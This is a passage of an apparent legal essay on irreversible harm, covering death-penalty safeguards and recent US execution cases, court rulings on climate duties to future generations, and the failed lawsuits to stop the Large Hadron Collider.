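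The criteria conflict most over the subspecies. Its extinction is permanent, but it has few birds, and biologists might be able to release mainland birds that look almost identical and eat the same insects. A judge who weighted all four criteria equally might consider this loss less serious than the drained wetland, although it is the only one of the three that nobody could reverse even in a thousand years.

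Whether the loss of the island subspecies is reversible depends on whether the law protects the subspecies itself or only its role on the island, and the criteria cannot settle that. Sometimes the legislature has already decided this. In *Amoco*, the U.S. Supreme Court explained that the snail darter case differed because the Endangered Species Act flatly banned the destruction of critical habitat, and everyone agreed that the dam would destroy it. A developer could offer the mainland birds as a replacement if a statute protects only "biodiversity" in general, but not if it protects the island subspecies as strictly as that Act protected critical habitat.

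## Extra safeguards for the death penalty

Nobody disputes that an execution is irreversible, so courts in death-penalty cases have to decide what should follow from that, rather than how to classify the harm, as they do with a drained wetland. On 2 July 1976, the U.S. Supreme Court required stricter procedures rather than banning executions. It upheld the death penalty in *Gregg v. Georgia* and struck down a law that made death sentences automatic in *Woodson v. North Carolina*.

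### A lookout and an automatic sentence

In June 1974 four men robbed a convenience store, and one of them shot the cashier dead. James Woodson had stayed in the car as a lookout. He said another of the men, Luby Waxton, had hit him and threatened to kill him to make him come along. Two of the robbers pleaded guilty to lesser charges and testified for the prosecution. Woodson insisted he was innocent and refused to plead guilty. He and Waxton both received death sentences. The jury had no choice about the sentence, because North Carolina's 1974 statute required death for every first-degree murder, including any killing during a robbery.

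North Carolina had adopted this rule, which removed the jury's choice between life and death, to satisfy the Supreme Court. In *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), the justices had objected to laws that let juries make that choice without any standards.

Justices Stewart, Powell and Stevens wrote the plurality opinion, which had the most support on the winning side but not a majority of the Court. They thought the statute only hid the problem. American juries had often refused to convict plainly guilty people when a conviction meant certain death, so jurors would still be choosing who lived through their verdicts. The statute gave them no standards for that choice and gave judges no way to review the sentences. It also treated everyone convicted of first-degree murder the same, whatever their role in the crime or their history.

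The plurality based this last objection on the finality of death. They reasoned that a death sentence differs more from life imprisonment than a 100-year prison term does from a term of one or two years, and that this created "a corresponding difference in the need for reliability" when a court decides that death is the right punishment. Justices Brennan and Marshall supplied the other two votes because they considered the death penalty unconstitutional in every case. Four justices dissented.

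The plurality demanded reliability in the choice of punishment but did not raise the standard for proving guilt. Juries in capital cases convict on proof beyond reasonable doubt, as they do in burglary cases.

### What each safeguard is meant to catch

Georgia's law, which the Court approved in *Gregg*, already had a separate penalty hearing and an automatic appeal. In *Ford v. Wainwright* (1986), the Court barred the execution of people who are not mentally competent. Other rulings excluded whole groups from the death penalty. Sikkenga's commentary on *Gregg*, also titled *Gregg v. Georgia*, lists among them offenders who were under 18 at the time of the crime and people with intellectual disabilities.

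| Safeguard | Error it is meant to catch |
|---|---|
| Individual sentencing | A death sentence that is excessive for this person's role or history, possibly including a lookout who acted under threat |
| Separate penalty hearing after the verdict | A jury that sentences without hearing about the defendant's life, or lets evidence about his character influence its verdict on guilt |
| Review on appeal | Legal mistakes at the trial, and sentences that look arbitrary |
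| Competence to be executed | The execution of someone who has become too mentally ill to understand why the state is killing him |
| Excluded groups | The execution of people whom the Court considers less culpable as a class |

These checks sometimes change the outcome. In May 2026 the Supreme Court voted five to four in *Pitchford v. Cain* to overturn a Mississippi man's conviction and death sentence. ABA Journal's *Supreme Court, rarely sympathetic in death penalty cases, finds a few* explains that the state court had wrongly concluded that he gave up his chance to challenge the prosecutor's reasons for removing Black jurors.

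The checks can also take years. In South Carolina, Gary Terry ran out of ordinary appeals in 2022, but his execution remained on hold while judges considered whether he had an intellectual disability (Laird, *Death row inmate is competent for execution, SC Supreme Court says*). They decided that he did not.

None of the five safeguards is a direct check on whether the jury convicted the wrong person. An appeal comes closest, but appeal courts mostly look for legal mistakes in the trial and seldom hear new evidence.

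### Why irreversibility does not secure a stay

A prisoner facing execution easily meets the irreparable-harm part of the general test for interim relief, but a court can still deny relief if his case is weak on the merits. In *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), the Supreme Court held that a stay of execution is not automatic. A prisoner who wants the justices to review his case must also show a reasonable chance that they will take it and a significant possibility that they will reverse. *Barefoot* also allowed appeals courts to speed up capital cases, but they must still decide a substantial appeal before the execution.

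Brooks's formula for preliminary rulings would make stays far easier to get. With the figures in his death-penalty example, a judge should grant one whenever the prisoner's argument has more than about a 5% chance of succeeding.

About ten years after a Texas jury convicted Leonel Herrera of murdering a police officer, he produced sworn statements that his brother, who had since died, was the killer. In *Herrera v. Collins* (1993), the Supreme Court held that new evidence of innocence is not by itself a ground for federal courts to review a state conviction. The prisoner must normally also show a separate constitutional violation, such as a prosecutor hiding evidence. The majority assumed, without deciding, that the Constitution would forbid executing someone who made a truly persuasive showing of innocence, but said the required showing would be extraordinarily high. It pointed to clemency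 from the governor as the traditional remedy. Texas executed Herrera a few months later.

The argument for finality in *Herrera* was partly that witnesses forget and evidence disappears, so a second trial ten years later may be less reliable than the first. This is a good reason to be suspicious of a late statement that blames a dead man, but a much weaker reason to ignore a DNA test, which can be more reliable than anything the jury heard.

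The Court relied on finality again in *Bucklew v. Precythe* (2019), which was about the method of execution. Vladeck, in *233. Why Did the Court Deny Lovelace v. Lee?*, summarises the test that *Bucklew* and two earlier cases established. The prisoner must show that the method carries a substantial risk of severe pain and identify a feasible alternative that would significantly reduce that risk. Russell Bucklew had a rare medical condition and asked Missouri to use nitrogen gas instead of lethal injection. Five justices ruled against him, partly because the reports he relied on called for more study of nitrogen. They also stressed that states and victims have an important interest in carrying out sentences on time, and that last-minute stays should be rare.

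The interest in finality justifies rejecting weak or needlessly late claims, since victims' families can wait for decades and prisoners have every reason to raise one claim after another. But it is a poor reason to execute someone before a court has considered a serious claim, because an execution, unlike a delay, is permanent.

### What the Supreme Court did in *Lovelace v. Lee*

Jeffery Lee met the *Bucklew* test in June 2026. He was on Alabama's death row for murdering two people in a pawnshop in 1998. His jury had voted 7–5 for life imprisonment, but the trial judge overrode the jury's vote. Alabama abolished judicial override in 2017, but not for people already on death row. Alabama Public Radio's *Fate of reported two dozen Alabama death row inmates appears in doubt* (2026) estimates that about two dozen others remain on death row because of an override.

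Alabama planned to execute Lee on 11 June by making him breathe pure nitrogen through a mask. The federal trial judge, Emily Marks, had found the method constitutional in May. On 8 June the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, reversed her. It accepted her finding that the prisoner would suffer for one to three minutes, but called this "intolerable", according to KSAT's *US appeals court raises concerns about Alabama’s use of nitrogen gas* (2026). It told her to consider a firing squad, which Lee had proposed as an alternative. The next day she found that a firing squad was feasible and would significantly reduce the risk, and permanently barred Alabama from executing Lee with nitrogen.

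Alabama asked the U.S. Supreme Court to lift the injunction. The Court's *Order List* (2026) states that the application "is denied" and that Justices Thomas, Alito and Gorsuch would have granted it, but gives no reasons for either position.

The Supreme Court left in place one judge's injunction against executing Lee with nitrogen gas, but did not rule on whether the method is constitutional. The injunction protected only Lee, and only from that method. Alabama's lawyers wrote in a filing, quoted in Alabama Public Radio's *Alabama death row inmate may face lethal injection* (2026), that the state was barred "only from executing him by nitrogen hypoxia". The headline of NHPR's *Supreme Court prohibits Alabama from using nitrogen gas for execution* therefore overstates the ruling, although the article calls Lee's victory temporary.

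The refusal was still unusual. Vladeck reports that states had won 21 of their 23 earlier requests to unblock an execution since October 2018. He suggests that Lee may simply have passed a test that the Court had made very hard. Alternatively, the Court may have refused because Alabama was challenging a permanent injunction issued after a full trial, and executing Lee would have ended the appeal before the justices could decide it. Vladeck had made this procedural argument in a brief against Alabama, and he accepts that nobody can tell which explanation is right.

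The procedural explanation resembles Bray's idea that courts should preserve their options. But every execution ends the prisoner's case, and the Court has usually allowed executions anyway. If the procedural explanation is right, the permanent injunction must have distinguished this case from the others.

The day after the order, Alabama asked for a new death warrant, for lethal injection. Lee had challenged that method years earlier, but he dropped the case in 2018 when he chose nitrogen, before the state had worked out how it would use the gas. He now argued that Alabama had agreed not to use lethal injection on him. Law360's *Ala. Executes Prisoner Who Challenged State's Methods* (2026) reports that a federal court found it had no jurisdiction over this question of state law. On 7 September a state court treated his claim as a challenge to the death sentence itself. The Supreme Court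 refused him a stay, and Alabama executed him on 17 September.

Lee's victory delayed his death by 98 days. The *Bucklew* test protects prisoners from a cruel method of execution, and to pass it, a prisoner must propose an alternative method. The test had no bearing on the jury's vote for a life sentence. More than 30 other men who chose nitrogen in 2018 remain on Alabama's death row, and the state has indicated it may still use the gas on prisoners other than Lee, according to Law360's *Ala. Ruling Leaves Executions In Uncharted Waters*.

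### How often are death sentences wrong?

For *A Broken System* (2000), James Liebman and colleagues studied 4,578 capital appeals between 1973 and 1995. They calculated that courts found serious error in 68% of the death sentences that went through full state and federal review.

Supporters of the death penalty can take this figure as evidence that the safeguards work, and opponents can reply that a system with so many bad trials probably misses some. The figure does not settle the argument, because courts overturn some sentences for faulty jury instructions even when the defendant is clearly guilty, and the study could not count mistakes that no court noticed.

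In 2014, Samuel Gross and colleagues tried to estimate those missed mistakes among people sentenced to death between 1973 and 2004. About 1.6% had been exonerated. But most prisoners leave death row because a court reduces their sentence to life imprisonment, and lawyers and judges then examine their cases much less closely. Gross and colleagues used survival analysis, a method common in medical research, to estimate that at least 4.1% would have been exonerated if everyone had stayed under threat of execution. The estimate depends on exonerations being a good guide to innocence, but some guilty people are cleared and some innocent people never find the evidence they need.

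In 2024, the Death Penalty Information Center, a research group critical of how states use the death penalty, counted the 200th exoneration from an American death row since 1973. According to the center's *North Carolina Legislature Passes Sweeping Criminal Law Legislation*, twelve people have been exonerated from North Carolina's death row since 1972. That is equivalent to nearly 3% of the 436 people the state sentenced to death between 1977 and 2006, although the two counts cover different years. One of the twelve, Henry McCollum, spent 30 years on death row.

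### North Carolina sets deadlines

States executed 47 people in 2025, up from 25 in 2024. But juries imposed only 23 new death sentences in 2025, compared with a peak of 325 in 1986, according to ABA Journal. States are therefore mostly executing people who were tried long ago, sometimes under rules that the state has since abandoned, as in Lee's case.

North Carolina has not executed anyone since 2006. In August 2025, a man stabbed Iryna Zarutska, a Ukrainian refugee, to death on a train in Charlotte, and legislators responded with a bill about bail and mental health. The radio station WHQR (2025) reported that state Senate leader Phil Berger introduced a death penalty amendment late on a Monday and that the House passed the bill the next day.

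The law, known as Iryna's Law, gives the state Supreme Court 24 months to review each new death sentence. Courts must also hear a prisoner's later challenges within 24 months of filing. Under the North Carolina General Assembly's *H307* (2025), a court can extend these limits only if it finds in writing that "extraordinary circumstances" exist. If a case had been waiting more than 24 months on 1 December 2025, the courts must schedule it by 1 December 2026 and hear it by 1 December 2027.

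Critics say this will rush courts into mistakes. Murphy, in *Rushed to Judgment*, calculates that the state Supreme Court would have less than six days for each of the 122 prisoners on death row, but this overstates the problem because trial-level courts will hear many of the challenges and the 2027 deadline does not cover every case. The shortage of defence lawyers is a more serious concern. Shelagh Kenney, who runs a law firm for capital defendants, told the news site The Assembly that the state has too few for a shorter process. The General Assembly's summary of the law lists money for ten more prosecutors in Charlotte's county but none for capital defence.

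Berger's complaint about delay is fair, since one man has been on death row since 1985. Deadlines could help an innocent prisoner who is waiting for a judge to review his evidence, but they are dangerous for one whose evidence has not turned up yet. Some of the twelve exonerated men needed decades. An opponent of the law told The Assembly that the twelve would be dead if it had existed at the time, but that is too strong, because each deadline covers only one stage and federal review would still follow.

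The safeguards that apply at trial have held up better under this pressure than those that depend on having time afterward. No state can return to automatic death sentences, and *Pitchford* shows that the Supreme Court will still overturn a conviction over jury selection. But the Court refused stays to about 25 prisoners in the same term, and under *Herrera*, a prisoner whose evidence of innocence emerges late relies heavily on state courts and the governor. North Carolina is now limiting the time its courts have to consider such evidence.

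Executions there are unlikely to resume soon. The Assembly reports that 121 of the 122 prisoners have pending claims, and that the law does not address more than 100 claims of racial bias under an earlier statute. Two court orders prevent the state from scheduling executions until those claims and the disputes over lethal injection are resolved. In the meantime, much depends on whether judges accept an overworked defence lawyer or a late laboratory result as an extraordinary circumstance.

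## Climate rulings on irreversible harm to future generations

A death row prisoner can go to court over a specific act the state plans, but no single decision will cause the harm from climate change, and many of the people it will harm most are children or not yet born. Courts have still held that this future harm creates duties for governments now. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court relied on the freedom that young people will need later, and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights declared an absolute ban on some irreversible damage. The ICJ and the European Court of Human Rights considered how much care governments must take.

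Two of these four rulings are binding, *Neubauer* (2021) on Germany and *KlimaSeniorinnen* (2024) on Switzerland. The other two, published in July 2025, are advisory opinions, in which judges explain what the law requires without ordering any state to do anything. Hunter, Salzman and Zaelke (2025) argue in *Supplement on the Climate Change Advisory Opinions* that the label "non-binding" is misleading, because the duties the judges describe are themselves binding and a later court can enforce them. That is true, but a state can still argue in the later case that the judges got the law wrong.

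### Future freedom in *Neubauer*

Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for so long that warming depends mostly on the total amount people emit. Any temperature limit therefore leaves a carbon budget, the amount the world can still emit before it passes the limit. If a country has 100 units left and uses 8 a year for ten years, it has 20 units for all later years, enough for two and a half years at the same rate.

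Germany's Federal Climate Protection Act of 2019 aimed to keep warming well below 2°C, and if possible to 1.5°C. It required the country to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 55% from 1990 levels by 2030, with yearly limits for each sector. Germany was meant to reach net zero in 2050, but the Act set no interim targets for the 20 years before that. The government was supposed to start setting them by ordinance in 2025. Several groups, including children and residents of Bangladesh and Nepal, complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that the Act was too weak.

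Germany's Federal Constitutional Court started from Article 20a of the Basic Law, the country's constitution, which requires the state to protect the natural foundations of life for future generations. In *Guiding principles* (2021), the headnotes to the decision, the court read Article 20a as a duty to protect the climate and reach climate neutrality. This duty does not automatically override other rights, but it carries more weight as the climate warms.

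The judges then considered Germany's share of the carbon budget, which a council of government advisers had estimated at 6.7 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020 onwards. The emissions that the Act allowed would have used up most of this share by 2030. After that, the duty to protect the climate could justify severe limits on driving, heating or farming. Someone who challenged those limits in 2035 would probably lose, because the limits would by then be constitutional. The judges concluded that they had to protect this person's freedom before Germany used up its budget. The official press release calls the present effect of these future limits an "advance interference-like effect", which Buser (2022), in *Of Carbon Budgets, Factual Uncertainties, and Intergenerational Equity*, considers a somewhat clumsy translation.

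The state therefore has to spread the burden of cutting emissions fairly over time, and people need enough notice to develop and adopt cleaner ways of living. The Act violated fundamental rights because it did not properly regulate cuts after 2030. The judges ordered the legislature to regulate those cuts by 31 December 2022, in a statute instead of a government ordinance. They left the existing targets in force.

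Under another headnote, when it is scientifically uncertain what is causing environmental harm, the legislature must take account of reliable indications of possible "serious or irreversible impairments". This rule closely resembles Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, but it is part of a constitutional duty that German courts can enforce.

Irreversibility also helped the complainants establish standing. They normally had to show that the law already affected them, but most of the harm they feared was decades away. The judges reasoned that a later complaint would be less effective because climate change is probably irreversible, which Buser finds simple and convincing. They also rejected the idea that a person lacks standing when a harm affects everyone.

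Most of the other claims failed. The judges did not find that Germany had breached its duty to protect the complainants' lives, health or property, and they did not order deeper cuts before 2030. They dismissed the complaints of two environmental groups because the groups had not shown that climate change violated their own rights. The complainants in Bangladesh and Nepal also lost. Climate change may well threaten them more than it threatens most Germans, but the argument about future freedom could not help them because German limits on driving or heating would never apply to them.

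People who are not yet born did not gain rights either. The right to future freedom belongs to people who are alive now. The state has a duty to later generations, but only under what German lawyers call objective law, which binds the state without giving any individual a matching right.

### Could the German judges have gone further?

The advisers' estimate suggested that the Act allowed too many emissions, but the judges thought it too uncertain to make the 2030 targets unconstitutional. Some complainants had used an emissions budget of 3.465 gigatonnes, about half the advisers' figure. The size of the budget depends on the temperature limit, the acceptable risk of passing it, and how countries divide the remaining emissions.

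Buser argues the judges could have reduced this uncertainty without taking over the legislature's job. They could have given Germany an equal share per person and chosen a temperature goal strict enough to avoid tipping points, beyond which a change such as the loss of an ice sheet continues on its own. He would also have adjusted the burden of proof.

Buser has a good point about uncertainty. The judges had held that the legislature must act on reliable signs of irreversible harm, yet they let doubts about the carbon budget count in the legislature's favour. His equal share is harder to defend as a purely legal minimum, because scientists can estimate the world's budget but cannot say how to divide it fairly. Buser could reply that shares based on wealth or past emissions would leave Germany with even less, so an equal share is a cautious starting point.

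The legislature responded to the ruling by doing more than the court had ordered. In 2021 it brought the date for climate neutrality forward to 2045 and raised the 2030 target to 65%. Buser writes that the legislature "trapped itself" on an ambitious path, since people can now bring new constitutional complaints if Germany falls behind.

### An absolute ban on irreversible damage

Chile and Colombia asked the Inter-American Court in January 2023 what human rights law requires of states in the climate emergency. The judges adopted Advisory Opinion 32/25 in May 2025 and published it on 3 July. By four votes to three, they declared a ban on human conduct that could irreversibly harm the "vital equilibrium" of the common ecosystem. They classified this ban as jus cogens, the same status as the bans on genocide and slavery, which means that states may not depart from it, even by treaty.

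Gehring writes in Columbia Law School's *Jus Cogens and the Climate Crisis* that the ruling was the first by an international court to recognize a ban on irreversible environmental harm as jus cogens. If the judges are right, any treaty that conflicts with the ban is void, no state can exempt itself by objecting, and all states must cooperate to end violations.

In *Climate Emergency and Human Rights* (2025), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' official summary, the judges reasoned from existing rights. People cannot enjoy the rights to life and health on a planet that no longer supports healthy life. International law protects some fundamental rights absolutely, and this protection would mean little if states could lawfully destroy the conditions it depends on. The judges therefore concluded that the duty to preserve those conditions must also be absolute. They relied on the principle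 of effectiveness, under which courts interpret rights so that they achieve their purpose. They added that the ban on destroying those conditions is necessary, reflects universal values and is compatible with existing law.

The court's president, Nancy Hernández López, dissented, as did Judges Humberto Sierra Porto and Patricia Pérez Goldberg. The same three opposed recognising Nature as a holder of rights. The court recognised the right to a healthy climate by five votes to two. But all seven judges agreed that there is a climate emergency and that states owe "enhanced due diligence" in response. The dissenters therefore accepted that the threat was severe but disagreed with the majority about some of the legal tools for dealing with it.

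### Can a regional court identify such a rule?

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a rule is jus cogens only if the international community of states as a whole accepts it as such. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, takes this to mean a very large and representative majority of states. A regional court can give its opinion on whether states have accepted a rule, but it cannot accept one on behalf of states in Asia, Africa or Europe.

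Gehring supports the ban but concedes that the judges did not follow the Commission's method. He argues that courts should interpret the requirement of acceptance more flexibly when human existence is at stake. He also points out that states including Vanuatu, Panama, Ghana and Burkina Faso suggested during the ICJ's climate proceedings that climate duties might be jus cogens. These states come from several regions, which helps to show that support is representative.

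But several other states explicitly rejected that status, and its few supporters fall far short of a very large majority. The argument from effectiveness gives a good reason to want an absolute ban, but it does not show that states have accepted one. In *La Oroya v. Peru* (2023), a binding judgment about pollution, the Inter-American Court had called only for the "progressive recognition" of such a rule. Its conclusion two years later is easier to defend as a proposal for international law than as a description of it.

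The ICJ did not declare a similar ban when it gave its own opinion three weeks later. It described climate duties as erga omnes, meaning that states owe them to the whole international community. This lets any state complain of a breach, but it does not make the duties jus cogens.

The scope of the ban is also unclear. In *The Inter-American Court of Human Rights and the Climate Emergency*, the Center for Justice and International Law (CEJIL), which gave Chile and Colombia technical support, interprets it to mean that no state may justify a decision if it knows, or should know, that the resulting emissions could have irreversible consequences. This reading is broad enough that it could outlaw every coal or gas power station immediately, because almost every tonne of carbon dioxide adds a little long-lasting warming. Yet the judges also told states to set emission targets that become stricter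 over time, which implies that some emissions will continue.

A narrower reading works better because the official summary refers to "massive and irreversible" damage, and Gehring's examples from the opinion involve very large harms, such as the irreversible loss of primary forests and the mass loss of species. Even under that reading, a court would have to decide who had broken the ban when thousands of companies and nearly 200 states had each caused part of the damage.

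Other parts of the opinion are easier to use. The judges said states should let a wide range of people sue over environmental harm, including people who live abroad. They told domestic courts to apply the rules of evidence flexibly and to reverse the burden of proof if necessary. They also described the right to a healthy climate as partly collective, protecting future generations and Nature as well as people alive today.

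### Due diligence at the International Court of Justice

Due diligence requires a state to take the steps one could reasonably expect from a careful state with its knowledge and resources, but not to guarantee that harm will never happen. This makes it more flexible than an absolute ban, and easier to reconcile with the fact that no country can end its emissions immediately.

The UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice for an opinion in March 2023, after a campaign by students from the Pacific islands. In *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025), the court unanimously found that states have duties to protect the climate under treaties, human rights law and customary law. Customary law binds states whether or not they have signed a particular treaty, and it requires them to act with due diligence to prevent significant harm to the environment. The standard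 is "stringent" and takes account of scientific knowledge, the precautionary principle and each state's resources.

A risk of significant harm is enough to trigger this duty, so nobody has to prove that the harm would be irreversible. The judges consider how likely and how severe the harm is, and permanent harm will presumably count as more severe. But Hunter and colleagues note that the ICJ mentioned nonlinear risks only briefly and, unlike the Inter-American Court, did not explicitly discuss tipping points. This gap matters because a state that delays for a year can partly make up for it with faster emissions cuts later if damage increases steadily, but not once an ice sheet has started an unstoppable collapse.

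In its opinion, the ICJ treated fairness between generations as a principle that guides how courts interpret other rules, but it did not give future people a separate claim.

Any state can complain of a breach, but a state seeking compensation for its own losses must show a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and its injury. If it shows this but cannot prove the exact extent of the damage, the ICJ may exceptionally award a general sum. This could help a flooded island whose losses are hard to price, but the island would still have to connect those losses to a particular state's wrongful conduct.

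Judge Yusuf criticised his colleagues for an "excessively formalistic approach" that ignored who had historically caused most emissions. Lang and Koecke argue that the public celebration of the opinion overstates what an advisory opinion can achieve. Their caution is reasonable, because a government can accept that the standard is stringent and still insist that its policies meet it.

### *KlimaSeniorinnen* and a binding test

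In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the European Court of Human Rights applied a similar duty to Switzerland's policies. The case was brought by four individual women and an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women, who face particular danger in heatwaves. In April 2024 the judges ruled by sixteen votes to one that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life. They held that this right includes effective protection from the serious effects of climate change on life, health and well-being.

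In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the European Court of Human Rights said that a state's main duty is to adopt and apply rules that can limit the existing and "potentially irreversible" future effects of climate change. Governments have wide discretion over the means, but much less over whether to set adequate goals. Switzerland breached this duty because it had not quantified its emission limits, through a carbon budget or otherwise, and had missed an earlier target. Switzerland argued that there was no established method for working out a national carbon budget, but the court was not convinced and noted that Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had rejected a similar argument in *Neubauer*.

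The German court granted standing to the individuals but not the environmental groups, while the European court granted it to the association but not the four women. An individual can bring a climate case in the European court only by showing intense personal exposure to the effects of climate change and a pressing need for protection. Under this test, not everyone in Europe can bring the same complaint, but even an elderly person who suffers in heatwaves may need an association to sue for them.

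The European judges also considered future generations when they allowed the association to bring the case. They held that states owe duties under the European Convention on Human Rights to people now alive. But they recognised that later generations will bear a growing burden and have no say in today's decisions, and they thought associations could help to correct this.

| Ruling | Legal force | What triggers the duty | Position of future generations | Who can bring a claim |
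|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Neubauer* (2021) | Binding on Germany | A law that pushes too much of the burden of cutting emissions into the future | The state owes them a duty, but they hold no individual rights | Individuals, but not environmental groups on their own behalf |
| *KlimaSeniorinnen* (2024) | Binding on Switzerland | Serious effects of climate change on life, health and well-being | Judges consider the burden on them, but the duties are to people now alive | Qualifying associations, and individuals who are especially exposed |
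| Advisory Opinion 32/25 (2025) | Advisory | For the ban, possible irreversible harm to the common ecosystem; for enhanced due diligence, climate risks to human rights | They share in a collective right to a healthy climate | Domestic law should allow a wide range of claimants |
| ICJ climate opinion (2025) | Advisory | A risk of significant harm to the environment | Fairness to them guides the interpretation of other rules | Any state, but only an injured state can claim compensation for itself |

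### What courts and governments have done since

Latin American judges have used Advisory Opinion 32/25 most directly. Under a doctrine called conventionality control, the Inter-American Court expects domestic authorities to follow its interpretations. In August 2025 a federal court in Porto Alegre, Brazil, relied heavily on the opinion when it suspended the operating licences of a coal mine and a coal-fired power station. It ordered the authorities to consider the projects' climate effects, including emissions from burning the coal. In June 2026 Costa Rica's Constitutional Chamber gave the government 18 months to make climate risks part of environmental impact assessments.

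A Colombian court used the opinion within three weeks of its publication. The court recognised the Santurbán páramo, a high mountain ecosystem that supplies water and stores carbon, as a holder of rights and prohibited new mining permits there. The Brazilian and Colombian decisions are under appeal. In Chile, the majority of the Constitutional Court dismissed on procedural grounds a challenge to faster project permits, and the opinion appeared only in a dissent.

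None of the decisions Hunter and colleagues describe relies on the jus cogens ban. Judges have mostly used the less disputed parts of the opinion, especially on impact assessments. A judge who can already suspend a licence has little reason to depend on a rule that three of the seven Inter-American judges rejected. Hunter and colleagues expect litigants to invoke the ban in future. Their supplement is a useful record, but they are not neutral about the opinion, because the institute that helped prepare it had filed a brief urging the court to require rapid emission cuts.

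Judges have mainly used the ICJ's opinion to interpret domestic law. In June 2026 a Paris court ruled that a French law on corporate responsibility covers climate change. It relied mostly on the law's history and international business guidelines, and cited the ICJ and *KlimaSeniorinnen* as further support. The court gave the oil company TotalEnergies six months to include emissions from customers' use of its products in its risk plan, but refused to impose reduction targets. TotalEnergies has appealed but must comply in the meantime.

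In August 2026, South Africa's Constitutional Court cancelled an oil and gas exploration right that the government had granted in 2014 without considering climate change or the precautionary principle. The court referred to both 2025 opinions and to a 2024 climate opinion from the law of the sea tribunal. A lower court would have let the company try to fix the problem through new consultation when the right came up for renewal. The Constitutional Court held that later consultation could not cure a flawed original decision, much as the American courts in *Peterson* and *Conner* required a study before the government gave up its power to refuse.

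Other courts have used the ICJ's opinion on narrower points:

- Mexico's Supreme Court cited it in February 2026, in a ruling that people living near a threatened ecosystem can sue without proving direct harm to themselves.
- A court in The Hague used it in January 2026, in a case about residents of the Caribbean island of Bonaire, to explain why formally adopting a climate policy is not enough. An appeal is pending.
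- Canada's Federal Court accepted in September 2025 that the opinion can influence how judges read domestic law, but struck out the claim before it for poor drafting and allowed the claimants to try again.

Governments have been less receptive. Switzerland's parliament declared in June 2024 that the country was already doing enough to comply with *KlimaSeniorinnen*, although the judgment is binding. In February 2026 the United States gave notice that it would leave the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, effective a year later.

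According to the ICJ, leaving a treaty does not end a country's duties under customary law, and a country outside the climate treaties has to show that its policies meet those duties. These duties would be hard to enforce in an American court. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court held that even a binding ICJ judgment against the United States did not automatically override state law, so an advisory opinion is unlikely to.

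## Lawsuits over a small chance of global catastrophe

In March 2008, two Hawaii residents asked a federal court to stop the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which they thought might destroy the Earth. The LHC is a 27-kilometre ring of magnets on the French-Swiss border in which CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, collides subatomic particles. The residents had a much harder task than the plaintiffs in the climate cases, where judges could rely on broad scientific agreement that the harm was real. Their lawsuit failed, as did similar ones in Europe, and none of the courts conducted its own review of whether the collider was safe.

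The plaintiffs, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho, said the collisions might create a tiny black hole that swallowed the planet, a "strangelet" that converted it into ultra-dense matter, or a magnetic monopole, a hypothetical particle that could start a runaway reaction.

CERN's main answer was that cosmic rays cause more energetic collisions all the time, and the Earth has survived them. *Law and the end of the world* (Cartlidge, 2010) explains a gap in this argument. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would fly through the planet, while one made by two beams meeting head-on might stay. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano replied in 2008 that some white dwarf stars are dense enough to trap even the fast black holes, and astronomers can see that those stars still exist.

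### The suit in Hawaii

Wagner and Sancho sued CERN and the American agencies that had helped pay for the collider. They argued that NEPA required the agencies to write an environmental impact statement. Judge Helen Gillmor of the District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the case, *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), for lack of jurisdiction.

NEPA requires an environmental impact statement only for "major Federal actions", so Gillmor considered how much the United States had paid and how much control it had. It had contributed $531 million, less than 10% of the $5.84 billion construction cost, and earlier courts had found shares of 10% and 6% too small. It was only a non-voting observer on CERN's council. She did not count money budgeted for running the collider, because unspent funds are not yet an "irreversible and irretrievable commitment of resources". The plaintiffs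 had also relied on the European precautionary principle, which was not part of American law.

Gillmor accepted that scientists disagreed and that the debate concerned "more than just the physicists", but she thought it belonged in politics. Proof that the collider had a 50% chance of destroying the Earth would not have affected her test, because the American share of the cost would still have been under 10%. Cuniberti (2008), in *Jurisdiction to Prevent the End of the World*, points out that she ruled only on the basis for federal jurisdiction that the plaintiffs had raised, so another basis, or a state court, might have been available.

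The appeal judges upheld the dismissal in August 2010, but on the different ground that Wagner lacked standing. In the Ninth Circuit's *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), they held that he had shown only a "speculative fear of future harm", not a credible threat. They also held that the American agencies would not have caused any such harm, because CERN owned and controlled the collider, and that a ruling against the agencies would not have helped him, because the plaintiffs had never properly served CERN with the lawsuit. The decision is not a precedent. *LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court* (Zyga, 2010) reports that by the time of the ruling the LHC had been running for about nine months, at up to half its full energy.

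Tan explains on a law journal's blog that the government had also argued that Wagner and Sancho had no personal injury because the collider could harm them only by destroying the whole world. The Ninth Circuit did not adopt this argument, which is fortunate, because a person who dies loses just as much when everyone else dies too.

The "credible threat" requirement is more reasonable, but it makes judges answer part of the scientific question before they hear any expert witnesses. Mank (2010) discusses *Summers v. Earth Island Institute*, a 2009 Supreme Court ruling that narrowed standing, and he has argued elsewhere that courts should require a "realistic threat" of harm. Judges would still have to decide which threats are realistic.

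### Other courts, other barriers

A Swiss court dismissed a suit because treaties give CERN immunity in the countries where it operates. When Wagner tried to stop an earlier collider on Long Island, the California courts said they had no jurisdiction over New York, and a New York court dismissed his second suit because he was still pursuing the first.

A German woman tried to get around CERN's immunity by suing her own government. She wanted it to use its CERN membership to prevent full-power operation. In February 2010 the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, ruled her complaint inadmissible because she had not substantiated it. It said she could not give "a coherent account of how her fears would come about", according to *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), and noted that scientists overwhelmingly considered the experiments safe.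 Unlike the jurisdictional rulings, this decision addressed the claim itself.

Opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, including the German biochemist Otto Rössler, asked the European Court of Human Rights to halt the collider's launch. The court refused in August 2008 but left their complaint about the right to life to be decided later, according to Swissinfo's *Court rejects protest against Big Bang machine*. It sent its refusal in a short email without reasons, so it is unclear whether the court found the evidence too weak.

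### Why the usual tests break down

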